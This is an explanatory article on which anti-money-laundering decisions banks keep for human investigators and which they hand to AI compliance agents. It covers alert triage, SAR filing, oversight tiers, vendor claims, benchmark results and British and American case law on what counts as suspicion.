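# Decisions banks reserve for human financial crime investigators

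## What does a bank's financial crime investigator decide, and where do AI agents come in?

Banks in most countries are legally required to watch for money laundering, which means passing criminal money through transactions that appear lawful, and to tell the authorities when they suspect it. They must also refuse to deal with people and companies under financial sanctions. Software first compares transactions with patterns and names with lists, and produces alerts, which are notices that a transaction or customer may need review. Bank employees called investigators then find out what explains each alert and decide its disposition, the recorded outcome, which can be closed, escalated or reported.

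A suspicious activity report, or SAR, is a confidential document that goes to the national financial intelligence unit. In the United States that unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and in Britain it is part of the National Crime Agency. Banks have recently begun to hand parts of their investigations to compliance agents, AI systems that carry out several steps of the work, such as gathering records, weighing them and recommending or making a decision. Butler (2026), in the Thomson Reuters Institute article *More SARs, not better ones*, described these agents in April 2026 as only beginning to move into actual use. Four decisions have usually stayed with people: whether to report a customer, whether a sanctions match is real, whether to close an account, and how to deal with law enforcement.

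### One alert from start to finish

In an invented example, a woman who runs a small catering company in Ohio deposits $9,200 in cash into her business account on Monday, $8,700 on Tuesday and $9,500 on Wednesday. On Friday she wires $26,000 to a company in Turkey that she has never paid before. US banks must file a routine report when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, and people with cash to hide often keep each deposit just below that amount, which bankers call structuring. Her bank's monitoring software has a rule for repeated deposits of between $7,000 and $10,000, so it produces an alert. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council's manual for US bank examiners, gives the same range as an example.

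People have decided on the rule, but no one has yet made a decision about the caterer. The FFIEC expects management to be able to explain its thresholds, and the compliance officer or senior management must generally approve changes.

The alert goes to a first-level reviewer, who can pass it on or close it as a false positive, a warning with nothing suspicious behind it. Colin Whitmore, a former financial crime director at the British bank NatWest, describes the usual arrangement in Ciobanu (2026), an article for the payments site The Paypers. Reviewers at levels 1 and 2 gather data and decide whether the alert needs more work, and level 3 investigators look into it in depth. Junior staff follow written procedures, and colleagues check the quality of their work. Some banks already let a machine-learning model close the obvious false positives. In the caterer's case, the reviewer sees that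 she normally deposits about $3,000 a week and passes the alert on. The reviewer might well have closed it if it had been June and she had been catering many weddings.

An investigator now builds a case by reading the file the bank compiled when the caterer opened her account, going through a year of transactions, searching the press and looking for the Turkish company in business registers. US banks do not have to confirm a crime, so the investigator does not have to prove one. For a payment above $5,000, like this one, one test is whether the bank knows of any reasonable explanation after examining the facts. The investigator finds a website selling catering ovens, but no invoice and no explanation for the cash. She writes up her conclusions and recommends filing a report.

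According to FFIEC, the findings behind that recommendation typically go to a final decision maker at a US bank, who may be one person or a committee. In a British firm, the nominated officer, often called the MLRO, receives internal reports of suspicion and decides whether to file. Two competent people could disagree about the caterer, and FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". It tells examiners to concentrate on whether the bank has a sound process. Examiners should not criticise a bank that followed its process and chose not to file, unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

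This last decision can be quick. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020), a notice on the paperwork that SARs create, estimates that it takes an average of 20 minutes to consider whether a case merits a first report, and 25 minutes to record why a case does not. FinCEN has since clarified that neither the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering statute, nor its regulations require a bank to document a decision not to file, according to JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports*. A closed case may therefore leave a less detailed record than a reported one.

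If the committee agrees with the investigator, staff write the narrative and have 30 days to file the SAR. The 30 days start when the bank determines, after an appropriate review, that the activity is suspicious, not when the software flags the deposits.

### A sanctions hit, a customer exit and a police request

The wire to Turkey could also have set off a sanctions alert. Screening software compares the names of customers and payees with sanctions lists. Suppose the oven seller's name nearly matches that of a listed company. An analyst compares addresses, registration numbers and owners to check whether the two are the same company. If they are, the hit is a true match and the bank may have to block the money, which means freezing it so that nobody can deal in it. Otherwise the hit is a false positive and the payment goes ahead. In Whitmore's account, sanctions hits enter the same process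 as monitoring alerts, where the lower levels clear hits and level 3 makes the final decision on harder cases. The customer is waiting for her payment to go through, so the bank has less time to decide than it does with a SAR.

Months later the cash deposits are still arriving, the bank has reported her three times, and somebody must decide whether to keep her as a customer. FFIEC expects banks to have procedures for repeat reports that include review by senior management and legal staff, and criteria for whether and when to close the account. A decision to end the relationship because of financial crime risk is called a customer exit. It draws on the same evidence as the SAR, but it also depends on what risk the bank will accept. Traditionally, an investigator prepares the file and others make the decision.

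US law enforcement agencies can ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for a named suspect. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects, which produced 64,259 positive responses. Looking up a name needs little judgment, but subpoenas and keep-open requests raise harder questions. A grand jury subpoena should prompt the bank to review the account, but does not by itself oblige it to file a SAR. If the bank does file, law enforcement discourages it from mentioning the subpoena in the report. In a keep-open request, an agency asks the bank to maintain a suspicious account so that the agency can watch the money. The bank should get that request in writing, with its purpose and duration, but still decides for itself whether to keep or close the account. The managers who were about to drop the caterer as a customer may therefore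 have a reason to wait that the first-level reviewer never hears about.

### Why there are so many alerts, and how many become reports

Monitoring rules check amounts, dates and countries but not the reason for a payment, so money for a wedding, an inheritance or the sale of a house can look as odd as a criminal payment. Retail Banker International, a trade publication, blames fixed thresholds and static patterns for an estimated false positive rate of 95% in traditional systems. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring* cites a 2025 study by the research firm Everest Group in which only 2% to 4% of alerts led to a SAR. That figure is a rough guide, because it is second-hand and Sanction Scanner sells screening software. EY's 2025 survey of Nordic banks found that they also struggle with high false positive rates and expect more alerts over the next two years.

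Because money launderers are rare, even a good rule can produce mostly false alerts. Imagine a bank with 100,000 customers, of whom 100 launder money, and a rule that catches 90 of the 100 while wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else. It flags 90 launderers and 1,998 innocent people, so about 4% of its alerts are right. A stricter threshold would cut the false alerts but miss more launderers, and banks have reasons to keep it loose. FFIEC instructs examiners that a bank should not tailor alert volumes solely to the staff it has. Sanctions screening flags even more broadly because missing a true match is unacceptable, according to *What Top Banks Have Learned After Decades of Fighting False Positives*, from the software vendor WorkFusion.

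All these rates count an alert as false if someone at the bank closed it, but nobody normally goes back to find out whether the customer was innocent.

Banks close most alerts before they become cases. A 2018 industry paper by the Bank Policy Institute, which FinCEN used for its 2020 estimates, found that 13 banks filed SARs on 42% of the alerts that had become cases. If 2% to 4% of all alerts end in a SAR and 42% of cases do, then about 5% to 10% of alerts become cases. The two figures come from different years and different banks, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that first-level reviewers close at least nine in ten alerts. These early closures therefore matter, along with the committee's vote, to the question of which decisions people still make.

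Many reports remain after this filtering. FinCEN counted 4.8 million SARs from all types of business in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, of which banks, savings associations and credit unions filed about 2.2 million. The gap between the two totals probably comes from follow-up reports, since Butler estimates that continuing and amended filings add about 20% to the lower one. In Britain, the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* show 866,616 SARs in the year to March 2025, about 84% of them from the banking sector through the agency's new portal.

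Ten filers, six of them banks, submitted nearly half of all US suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2019, according to FinCEN, while more than half of the 12,148 filers submitted fewer than ten each. If a few of the largest banks change how they use AI agents, the national figures will change too. In the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024), FinCEN estimates that each SAR takes 1.98 hours of work, or 8.6 million hours for the reports of 2022. That estimate excludes running the monitoring system, reviewing alerts and assembling cases, which are the tasks banks most want to automate.

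### What a compliance agent adds

Banks have automated parts of this work for years. Rules test whether a condition holds, more adaptive systems compare a customer with her own past or with similar customers, and scoring models rank alerts by risk. These systems all produce a flag or a number, and a person has to find out what it means.

A compliance agent investigates what the activity means. *AMLBench* (2026), a benchmark built from real cases of money laundering on blockchains, includes an agent simple enough to follow step by step. It starts with a description of the case, a time window and some initial clues. A language model chooses a query, the result is added to a running history, and the model uses the whole history to choose its next query. The loop ends when the model requests no more data and submits a structured finding. Nobody writes the sequence of queries in advance. At the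 caterer's bank, an agent of this kind might look up the Turkish payee, find six other customers who have paid it, and examine their cash deposits, none of which a rule about one customer's deposits would do.

How much authority such a system has depends on the stage at which its work stops. Some only gather evidence. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes one such assistant, built on the language model GPT-4o-mini. Its instructions require it to query the bank's database when it needs specific facts, cite what it finds, avoid speculation and point out missing information. A human analyst asks the questions and draws the conclusions.

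An agent can also recommend a disposition. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tests a system that collects policy guidance, customer details and transactions, separately lists the evidence for suspicion, the evidence against it and what is missing, and then recommends whether to escalate. The paper also tests whether the recommendation and its reasons change as they should when small facts in a case are altered. In the tests, 98% of the citations were valid, but the escalation decisions scored an F1 of only 0.62. F1 has a maximum of 1 and falls when a system escalates needlessly or misses cases that needed escalating. This system's citations were more reliable than its judgment, though results from one research system don't establish what the best current models can do.

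Finally, a bank can let the agent decide, so that an alert closes without anyone looking at it. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* recommends something close to this for much of the work. Groups of agents would handle investigations from alert to case closure, and people would step in for the most complex exceptions, typically less than 15% to 20% of the total. McKinsey claims productivity gains of 200% to 2,000% from its own experience, compared with 15% to 20% for AI that only helps investigators. However, it sells advice on such projects, and the article offers no independent check. Whitmore is warier. He has little objection to automating the preparation, but asks what will then stop the push to automate the decision.

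The boundaries are also less firm than they look, because what an agent omits can determine what the investigator decides. If an agent gathers the caterer's records but leaves out the other six customers, the investigator who reads its summary will probably close the case, even though the decision is formally hers.

### Two kinds of error

A bank can close a case it should have reported, or act against an innocent customer. These mistakes harm different people.

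If the caterer really is laundering money and the reviewer closes the alert, the reviewer loses nothing, but the victims of the underlying crime are harmed and investigators never receive the lead. FinCEN reports that 11.7% of the criminal investigations the IRS opened in fiscal 2025 began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, usually a SAR. The bank can also be fined if a supervisor later discovers a pattern of failures. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties that year in three cases, including one against TD Bank.

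Suppose she is honest and was buying ovens. If the bank files a SAR, it is not allowed to tell her, so she cannot correct the mistake. FFIEC notes that federal law also protects the bank from civil liability for the disclosure, which leaves her with little recourse even if she finds out. A mistaken SAR may never affect her life, though it wastes some police time. But a wrongly blocked payment or closed account harms her immediately, and she has to explain to her suppliers why she cannot pay them.

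This gives banks more reason to file a SAR than to hold one back. Jim Richards, a former head of anti-money-laundering at Wells Fargo, told Butler that no institution has ever got into trouble for filing too many SARs, whereas enforcement follows missed and late ones. He expects agents to produce more reports, but not necessarily better ones. Cheap automation could equally reduce reporting, since a bank under pressure to cut costs has a strong reason to let an agent clear its backlog by closing alerts. Outsiders could not tell from the falling backlog whether the agent had closed the right alerts.

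## Which decisions do banks let agents take alone, and which do they keep for people?

A bank that wants an agent to clear its backlog has to settle how far the agent may go before a person looks at the work. The possible answers fall into four decision-rights tiers, or levels of authority:

1. The agent acts alone.
2. The agent acts, and people check a sample of its decisions afterwards.
3. The agent recommends, and a person decides.
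4. People do the work and decide.

Banks can truthfully claim human oversight in both tier 2 and tier 3, but people review far less in tier 2. If a tier 2 agent closes 10,000 alerts in a month and staff recheck 200 of them, nobody looks at the other 9,800. In tier 3, a person has to approve all 10,000. People in the industry often call tier 3 "human in the loop" and tier 2 "human on the loop", though they use both phrases loosely.

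Banks divide the common decisions roughly as follows, judging by what they and vendors published in 2026. Practices differ, and some banks keep their agents out of tiers 1 and 2 altogether.

| Decision | Tier | How it usually works |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an obvious false positive | 2 | The agent closes the alert and staff check a sample. Cautious banks use tier 3. |
| Escalating an alert | 1 | The agent passes the alert on, and a person sees it at the next stage. |
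| Filing a SAR | 3 | The agent drafts the report and a person decides whether to file. |
| Not filing after an investigation | 3 | The agent sets out the evidence and a person decides. |
| Confirming a true match | 3 | The agent compares names and details, and a person confirms. |
| Exiting a customer | 3 | The agent assembles the file and managers decide. |
| Answering the police | 4 | Staff read the request and decide how to respond. |

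Brian Borawski, a deputy anti-money-laundering officer at the US bank M&T, gave a similar list at a conference in Florida in 2026. According to SymphonyAI's *What is the reality of the AI Agents conversation?* (2026), he wanted people firmly in charge of SAR filings, complex sanctions decisions, the acceptance of higher-risk customers, account restrictions and exits. His test was whether the bank is accountable to a regulator for the decision or the decision materially affects a customer. His views come second-hand from Brian Ferro, who chaired the discussion and wrote the account. Ferro is a product director at SymphonyAI, which sells compliance software.

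Kunal Bisariya of TD Bank Group went further on the same panel, arguing that AI in its current state reaches conclusions but doesn't make decisions at all. Ferro took from this that a whole layer of staff will move into oversight jobs, checking samples of the model's output. That doesn't fit well with Bisariya's view, because the agent's conclusion would in effect be the decision on every alert outside the sample.

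### A wedding-season alert and a closed account

Whether a bank lets an agent take a decision alone or keeps it for a person depends mostly on whether the bank can undo it, whether it has legal effects, how much judgment it needs, and how serious a mistake would be. The caterer from the earlier example can illustrate both kinds of decision.

Suppose it is June, and she deposits $8,000 in cash on each of two Mondays, which triggers an alert in the monitoring software. Her records show the same pattern in the last three summers, along with payments to a marquee company. If the agent closes the alert, her account keeps working, nobody outside the bank receives a report, and the bank can reopen the alert later. Comparing her deposits with those of earlier summers takes little judgment, and if she is laundering money, her next deposits will probably trigger another alert. A bank could reasonably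 put this decision in tier 2.

Suppose a bank has filed three reports of suspicious activity on a business owner and is considering closing her account. She could miss a payroll while she looks for another bank, and reopening the account a month later would not bring back the customers she lost. Closing the account also ends a contract. An agent can assemble the file, but the evidence does not determine how much risk the bank should accept, so a person should make this decision.

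One weakness of this comparison is that a bank can reverse a wrongly closed alert only if somebody discovers the mistake. A caterer who unfairly loses her account will call the bank promptly, but a money launderer won't report an alert that the agent should have kept open. A bank that considers only whether it could undo a decision will therefore tend to automate the decisions whose errors stay hidden.

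### What named banks say their agents do

Starling, a British digital bank, has publicly claimed the most autonomy for its agent. The Paypers reported in October 2026 that the agent investigates a transaction-monitoring alert, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. Starling built the agent into its core banking engine, so the agent can read live transactions and past behaviour without waiting for data from separate systems.

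Starling's speed alone does not show which tier it belongs in, because an agent that reaches a decision in 17 seconds could either close the alert itself or leave it in a queue for a person to approve. Starling has not disclosed how far people review the decisions, its alert volumes or false positive rates, or whether the agent runs on Starling's own language model or another company's. Outsiders have some reason to want these details, because the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, fined Starling £29 million in 2024 for failings in its financial crime controls. Bernadette Smith, Starling's chief customer and banking officer, expects the future of this work to depend on agents operating in milliseconds rather than larger teams of analysts. People cannot approve each decision at that pace, so her forecast makes sense only if they check samples or exceptions.

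Amalgamated Bank in New York has chosen tier 3. FIS, a large supplier of banking software, built the bank's agent on Claude models with support from the AI company Anthropic, which makes them. Amalgamated and the Canadian bank BMO were the development partners. FIS (2026) says every output is a recommendation and no case can close without explicit confirmation from an analyst. Each statement links to the record it came from, and the system logs the recommendation, the reasoning and the analyst's final decision. When the pilot began in May, Amalgamated Bank (2026) said its investigators would keep full authority over decisions, including SAR filings.

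However, the analyst at Amalgamated starts with a summary that already reflects what is normal for the customer, because the agent compares the alert with the customer's type, history and expected behaviour before it assembles any evidence. One of FIS's examples is telling a seasonal rise in cash deposits from deposits kept just under the reporting threshold. That was the main question in the caterer's case, and here the agent answers it before the analyst opens the file. The links to the records make it easier for her to disagree, but only if she chooses to follow them.

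FIS may not plan to stay in tier 3 permanently. In the May announcement of the project, FIS chief executive Stephanie Ferris said that every bank wants "AI that acts, not just assists", while Jonathan Pelosi of Anthropic said that every decision stays with the investigator. Both statements can be true of the current product, but Ferris was describing what she thinks banks want to buy next.

Commerzbank in Germany makes the broadest promise. Hans-Georg Beyer, its chief credit risk officer and former head of compliance, said in a McKinsey report of October 2026 that "all judgments remain with our team" (summarised in The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*). Osman Saçarçelik, who runs the bank's global anti-money-laundering standards, told Ifrim (2026) in *AI governance in AML compliance* that people outside the regulated industry might imagine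 AI making decisions from end to end. The realistic uses he listed were preparatory, such as regulatory research, policy drafting and risk assessments, with experts who verify the output and remain accountable. He also named over-reliance on AI as a risk and wanted a culture in which staff challenge its output.

Computer Weekly's *Commerzbank to cut 3,000 jobs as it ‘leverages AI even more’* reports that Commerzbank is cutting about 8% of its workforce and plans to use agents to support entire processes, including the identity and background checks known as know-your-customer. The cuts are across the whole bank, not specific to compliance. A smaller team could still make every judgment, but each member might have more to make.

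Vendors promise similar limits to banks that want them. Genpact, which runs financial crime operations for large banks, released an agent in July 2026 that completes first-level investigations of alerts. AMP, a financial services company in Australia and New Zealand, is one of the first to deploy it. Genpact (2026) says that analysts make the final decisions and that the system takes no regulated action without human approval. The product is in tier 3 because Genpact promises that analysts make the final decisions. The promise about regulated action would be weak on its own, since a bank might not count closing an alert as a regulated action.

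### How much time the agents save

Several of these organisations have published figures for time saved, based on different kinds of evidence. The Omaha bank FNBO says that agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, 2026). KPMG's *Mind the gaps* draws on interviews with 20 compliance leaders at US banks. Bretton, which sells compliance agents, gives figures for its own product in *What 'Bank-Grade' Agentic AI Really Means* (2026).

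| Source | Claimed effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| FNBO, in Crosman | Half the time to research an alert | The bank's own statement |
| McKinsey, in The Tribune | Over 40% less human processing time | A consultant's account of unnamed banks |
| KPMG | Preparation cut from 45 minutes to seconds | Interviews, by a firm that sells related services |
| Bretton | First-level triage 83% faster | Vendor claim |
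| Amalgamated, in FIS | Over 90% less time on first-level alerts, about 98% less on deeper cases, over 80% less on SAR narratives | Projection |
| Genpact | Up to 80% less handling time | Vendor projection |

None of these figures was independently measured. Starling is not in the table because it has not published how long its investigations took before it started using the agent, so the time saved cannot be calculated from the 17-second figure.

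The largest figures have the weakest evidence. Amalgamated compared its existing workflows with what it expected the agent to be able to do, and FIS published the result while the agent was still being rolled out. The Paypers (2026) points out that the figures are projections, not results from live use. Taken literally, a 98% cut would shorten a four-hour investigation to about five minutes, including the analyst's time checking it. FIS has been imprecise about such claims before, promising in its May announcement to cut investigations from hours to minutes in one place and from days to minutes in another.

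McKinsey's October report estimates smaller gains than its earlier publication. It says human effort could fall by 30% to 50%, which would let the same staff handle about 43% to 100% more cases. The earlier claim of gains of up to 2,000% assumed that one person would supervise 20 or more agents, with quality checks on a sample, which is tier 2 for most of the work. In the October report, agents prepare documented recommendations, and people assess the findings, deal with gaps in the information and remain responsible for the decisions. Keeping a person in each case probably explains part of the difference, but the two publications do not cover exactly the same work, so the figures do not show how much.

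McKinsey also says that agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when measured against predefined checklists. This result is useful but limited, because a report can cover every item on a checklist, such as where the money came from, and still be wrong.

### Will regulators accept an AI as the final actor?

According to KPMG, "Regulators simply won't accept AI as the final actor on a case disposition." A financial crime specialist at a large bank told KPMG that a computer cannot be the last actor on the audit log for a decision on a suspicious activity report, and said the reason is regulatory rather than a cultural preference.

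Products already on sale do not fit the claim. Bretton advertises automatic closure for lower-risk decisions, human review for high-risk work, and "up to 100% automation" of first-level sanctions reviews. If an agent closes an alert without a person's approval, the agent is the final actor on that alert. Bretton says its agents have completed more than 1.2 million investigations and saved over 195,000 hours of manual work. That is about ten minutes saved per investigation, which suggests that most were the kind of quick check a first-level reviewer does.

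KPMG reports that agents are eliminating 80% to 90% of false positive alerts in sanctions screening, which is hard to reconcile with its rule. It does not say whether a person approves each elimination, but if someone had to, much of the saving would disappear.

The interviewee's statement is easier to defend than KPMG's because it covers only the SAR decision, while KPMG's covers every disposition. Bretton, FIS and Genpact all sell help with investigations, but none advertises an agent that files SARs without a person's approval. The interviewee's statement therefore describes industry practice on filing reasonably well, though not practice on closing alerts.

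Both sides also have a commercial interest in what banks believe. KPMG offers experienced investigators as part of its managed services, so it gains if banks think a person must be involved, while Bretton gains if they think the opposite. An automatic closure feature shows only that a vendor expects to sell it. A bank may have switched it off, or its examiners may not have looked at it yet. KPMG cites no statute or supervisory rule for its claim in the article.

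### Closing an alert is also a decision not to report

A SAR can only come from an alert that a person or agent has passed on. When an agent closes an alert at the first level, the committee or nominated officer who decides on SARs never sees it, so the bank has in effect decided not to report that activity. Yet banks talk about closing alerts and filing SARs as though they were separate decisions.

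In an invented example, a bank has 100,000 alerts in a year. Its agent closes 90,000 of them, and only one closure in 200 is wrong. People investigate the other 10,000 and file reports on 42% of them, the rate for cases in the 2018 industry survey.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts the agent closes | 90,000 |
| Closures that should have led to a SAR | 450 |
| Cases that people investigate | 10,000 |
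| SARs that people decide to file | 4,200 |

A person approved all 4,200 reports the bank filed, so the bank can accurately say that people make its SAR decisions. But it also failed to file 450 reports, more than one for every ten it filed, and no person made those decisions. If staff recheck 1% of the closures, their sample will contain four or five of these errors on average, and staff will still have to recognise them as errors.

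The same gap exists when junior staff close the alerts, and they make mistakes too. But an agent may misread every payment of the same type in the same way, while twenty reviewers will make different mistakes. The agent's consistency makes the problem worse until somebody notices it. After that, it can make the problem easier to fix, because a bank with a good audit trail can find and reopen all the alerts the agent closed for the same bad reason. The bank would struggle to trace a former employee's mistakes that way.

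Borawski's list reserves SAR filings for people, but if agents may close alerts, agents still make most of the decisions not to report.

### Does the boundary follow ability or law?

Banks might keep some decisions for people because agents make them badly, or because the banks believe the law requires it. If ability were the reason, banks would let agents make the decisions they make well, keep the rest for people, and hand over more as models improve.

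*AMLBench*, the benchmark described earlier, gives some evidence about agents' ability. Its 24 cases are cryptocurrency thefts and similar incidents from 2018 to 2025, with about 5 million transfers on the Ethereum blockchain. The agent has up to 50 rounds of queries to work out which transfers belong to each case. The researchers compare its list with labels it cannot see, taken from earlier studies of the same incidents. They report precision, the share of submitted transfers that were correct, and recall, the share of relevant transfers that the agent submitted.

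Using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with one run per case, the agent averaged 81% precision and 60% recall, but its failures differed greatly between cases. In the theft from the exchange Bybit, 94% of the 2,085 transfers it submitted were correct, but it found less than 1% of the almost 200,000 transfers that belonged to the case. Recall was below 2% in each of the three largest cases, though a higher limit on queries might have helped. In the BadgerDAO case, the agent retrieved all 189 relevant transfers during its search but submitted only six transfers, five of which were wrong. In the ATO case, it submitted every relevant transfer along with 282 irrelevant ones.

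Some of the omissions were defensible. In one case, the agent left out 193 labelled transfers that it had seen, but 192 of them had a value of zero. In another, it dropped payments, as a careful investigator might have done, because it could not confirm that they still contained the stolen money after that money was mixed with other funds.

The choice of model mattered too. On the Bybit case, GPT-6 Astra submitted about half of the relevant transfers it had come across, while three GPT-5.6 models submitted less than 5% of theirs. One of those three had come across slightly more relevant transfers than Astra. Starling doesn't disclose which model it uses, although the choice could make a large difference to the results.

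In the typical case, what the agent submitted was mostly right, but it left out a good deal. A decision to file rests on what the investigation found, while a decision to close rests on there being nothing more to find. This evidence suggests that an agent's findings deserve more trust than its failure to find anything more. That would argue for having people decide closures, whereas banks that allow automatic closure reserve the filing decisions for people instead.

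An ordinary alert, however, is much closer to the small cases than to Bybit, because it concerns one customer and perhaps a few hundred payments. The agent retrieved every relevant transfer in 14 of the 24 cases. A bank's reviewer also has to decide every time whether anything is wrong, which the benchmark doesn't test because all its cases start from a known incident. The research triage system in the previous section did have to decide whether to escalate, and its decisions were much less reliable than its citations. The researchers score the agent against labels, not against human investigators, who might also miss most of the Bybit transfers in the time available.

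The evidence on agents' ability is mixed, and it does not match how banks have divided decisions between agents and people. Bankers mostly give other reasons for the division. Borawski's test is accountability and the effect on the customer, which even an agent that never made a mistake would fail. KPMG's interviewee cited regulation, and Saçarçelik says that supervisors now ask where human oversight sits in the process. Bisariya is the exception, arguing that current AI cannot reason well enough to decide.

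Cost probably explains the rest. Most alerts close at the first level, so automating that level saves the most labour, and a wrong closure rarely leads to a complaint. If this is right, better models alone will not lead banks to take SAR filing away from people. They will make it easier for banks to move more closures from tier 3 to tier 2, a change customers could not notice.

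## Can a machine form the suspicion that reporting law requires?

One of KPMG's interviewees said that regulation prevents a computer from making the final decision on a suspicious activity report. The most likely legal basis for that view is the word "suspect". Banks in the United States and Britain have to report customers they suspect, and suspecting is normally something people do. If software can't suspect anyone, a bank might need a person to form the suspicion before it has anything to report. However, both countries also hold banks or their staff responsible when they had good reason to be suspicious but weren't, and that test depends less clearly on what anyone was thinking.

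### The tests in American and British law

The US rule for national banks is set out in the eCFR's *§ 21.11 Suspicious Activity Report*, part of the government's online text of federal regulations. A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of three things:

1. The money comes from illegal activity, or the customer is trying to disguise where it came from.
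2. The customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's rules, as in structuring.
3. The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for this customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation "after examining the available facts".

FinCEN has its own rule for banks, also in the eCFR, which repeats the second and third of these almost word for word.

Britain's test comes from the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, which Mr Justice Supperstone summarised in the High Court's *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012). Under section 330, any bank employee commits a crime if she knows or suspects that someone is laundering money, or has reasonable grounds to, and fails to report it. She can report to the authorities, but normally she tells the bank's nominated officer. Section 331 applies the same test to him, so he must report to the authorities if what she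 told him makes him suspicious or gives him reasonable grounds to be.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The bank | Each employee, then the nominated officer |
| Subjective test | "Knows" or "suspects" | Knows or suspects |
| Objective test | "Has reason to suspect" | Has reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting |
| Penalty for not reporting | Supervisors can act against the bank and its staff | Up to five years in prison for the individual |

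The subjective test depends on what somebody actually thought. Under the objective test, a court considers whether the facts should have made a banker suspicious. If a reviewer honestly sees nothing odd in the caterer's three cash deposits, each just under $10,000, she has no suspicion under the subjective test, but she may still have had reason to suspect under the objective one.

### What British judges mean by suspicion

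Hilda Da Silva's husband managed coffee bars at King's Cross station in London and claimed wages for three employees for periods when they did no work. The wages went into her bank accounts, and a jury convicted her of helping him keep the money while knowing or suspecting that he was a criminal. The trial judge had told the jury that any "inkling or fleeting thought" would be enough.

In *Regina v Hilda Gondwe Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal thought that phrase could mislead a jury, but upheld the conviction. The court held that someone suspects if she thinks it possible that the money is criminal and the possibility is "more than fanciful". Mere unease isn't enough, but she doesn't need reasonable grounds. If a person has a suspicion but honestly dismisses it after further thought, the trial judge might have to tell the jury that the suspicion must be a settled one.

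Da Silva was convicted under an older statute, but the Court of Appeal soon applied its definition of suspicion to banks and the 2002 Act. In *K Ltd v National Westminster Bank Plc & Ors* (2006), a company told NatWest to pay £235,000 for a consignment of mobile phones. NatWest suspected that the money was criminal and refused to pay until it had the authorities' consent. The company complained that a bank could too easily claim a groundless suspicion. Lord Justice Longmore replied that "The relevant bank employee either suspects or he does not." The employee did not need good reasons for the suspicion.

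A person can easily meet this standard, and software would meet it constantly if a probability were enough. At the invented bank with 100,000 customers, about 4% of the alerts were right, and a one-in-25 chance that a flagged customer is laundering money is arguably more than fanciful. But the court's definition requires somebody to think that the possibility exists, and it isn't obvious that storing a risk score in a database counts as thinking.

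### Whose suspicion counted in Shah v HSBC

Jayesh Shah, a businessman based in Zimbabwe, moved about $28 million to HSBC's private bank in London in July 2006. When he asked for it back in September, the bank suspected that the money was criminal property and delayed the transfer while it sought consent from the authorities. It delayed three more payments over the next few months, and told him only that it was complying with its legal obligations. One was for about $7,000 to a former employee, who went to the Zimbabwean police. The authorities there later seized Shah's investments, and he sued HSBC for more than $300 million.

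In the High Court case *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2009), Shah argued that a suspicion generated automatically by a computer program would not count, because no human would hold it. Mr Justice Hamblen said this "may well be correct" if no human held the suspicion, but he thought the situation unlikely ever to arise because people would inevitably be involved in deciding to report.

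In the Court of Appeal's *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010), Lord Justice Longmore was less sure about the principle, writing that the position on a mechanically generated suspicion "may be less clear in theory". But he too found it almost impossible to imagine a report without human input. HSBC's solicitor had given evidence that at least three employees suspected each transaction, so neither judge had to decide the point. Their remarks therefore don't settle the law. They also depend partly on the assumption that banks' reports involve human input, and a bank could now produce reports without it.

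Hamblen had dismissed Shah's claim over the delayed payments without a trial, since Shah did not accuse the bank of bad faith. In 2010 the Court of Appeal let the claim continue because HSBC had to prove that it really had been suspicious, a change that matters for banks using agents. *Suspicious Minds* (2011), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance on a further appeal, explains that a bank in this position must disclose enough to show that it had the suspicion when it made the report.

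At the trial, Supperstone had to decide which natural person's suspicion counted as HSBC's. Shah's lawyers pointed to the relationship and compliance staff who handled the account. The judge chose the nominated officer, Michael Wigley, because Wigley was responsible for deciding whether to report and made that decision independently. Nobody could produce a document appointing him, and a different HSBC company employed him, but it was enough that he did the job in practice. An account manager who becomes suspicious must still tell the nominated officer, who then has to make up his own mind.

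Wigley's six days of evidence show how little the law required of that decision. His office received about 10,000 internal reports a year, roughly 40 every working day, and sent about 4,500 of them to the authorities. One of his clerks drafted the report on Shah. Wigley kept no note of his own reasons and accepted that the wording was very poor. He hadn't spoken to the account manager, who had checked Shah's explanation for the transfer with his Swiss bank. Wigley agreed that speaking to the manager would have removed one of his grounds for suspicion.

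He also agreed that the reasons in the written report alone would probably not have made him suspicious. The judge still believed that he had been suspicious, and accepted seven reasons, including the size of the transfer, how quickly the money was due to leave again and his colleagues' concerns.

Nothing in this reasoning suggests that HSBC would have lost if a compliance agent had gathered the facts and drafted the report. But Supperstone found that Wigley had taken in the information, investigated it and reflected before deciding. A nominated officer who approves a batch of agent-written reports without opening them has done none of that. The agent's log would probably record its reasons far better than Wigley's file recorded his, but it wouldn't prove what the officer thought.

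One person's suspicion can also cover several transactions. HSBC had no separate suspicion about the last two payments, and delayed them only because it had already reported the first two. The judge was satisfied that Wigley's suspicion lasted throughout. A bank could therefore have an agent apply a nominated officer's existing suspicion to later payments from the same account, and the bank's legal argument would be stronger than if the agent had started the process alone.

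### The bank that asked to file reports without an investigator

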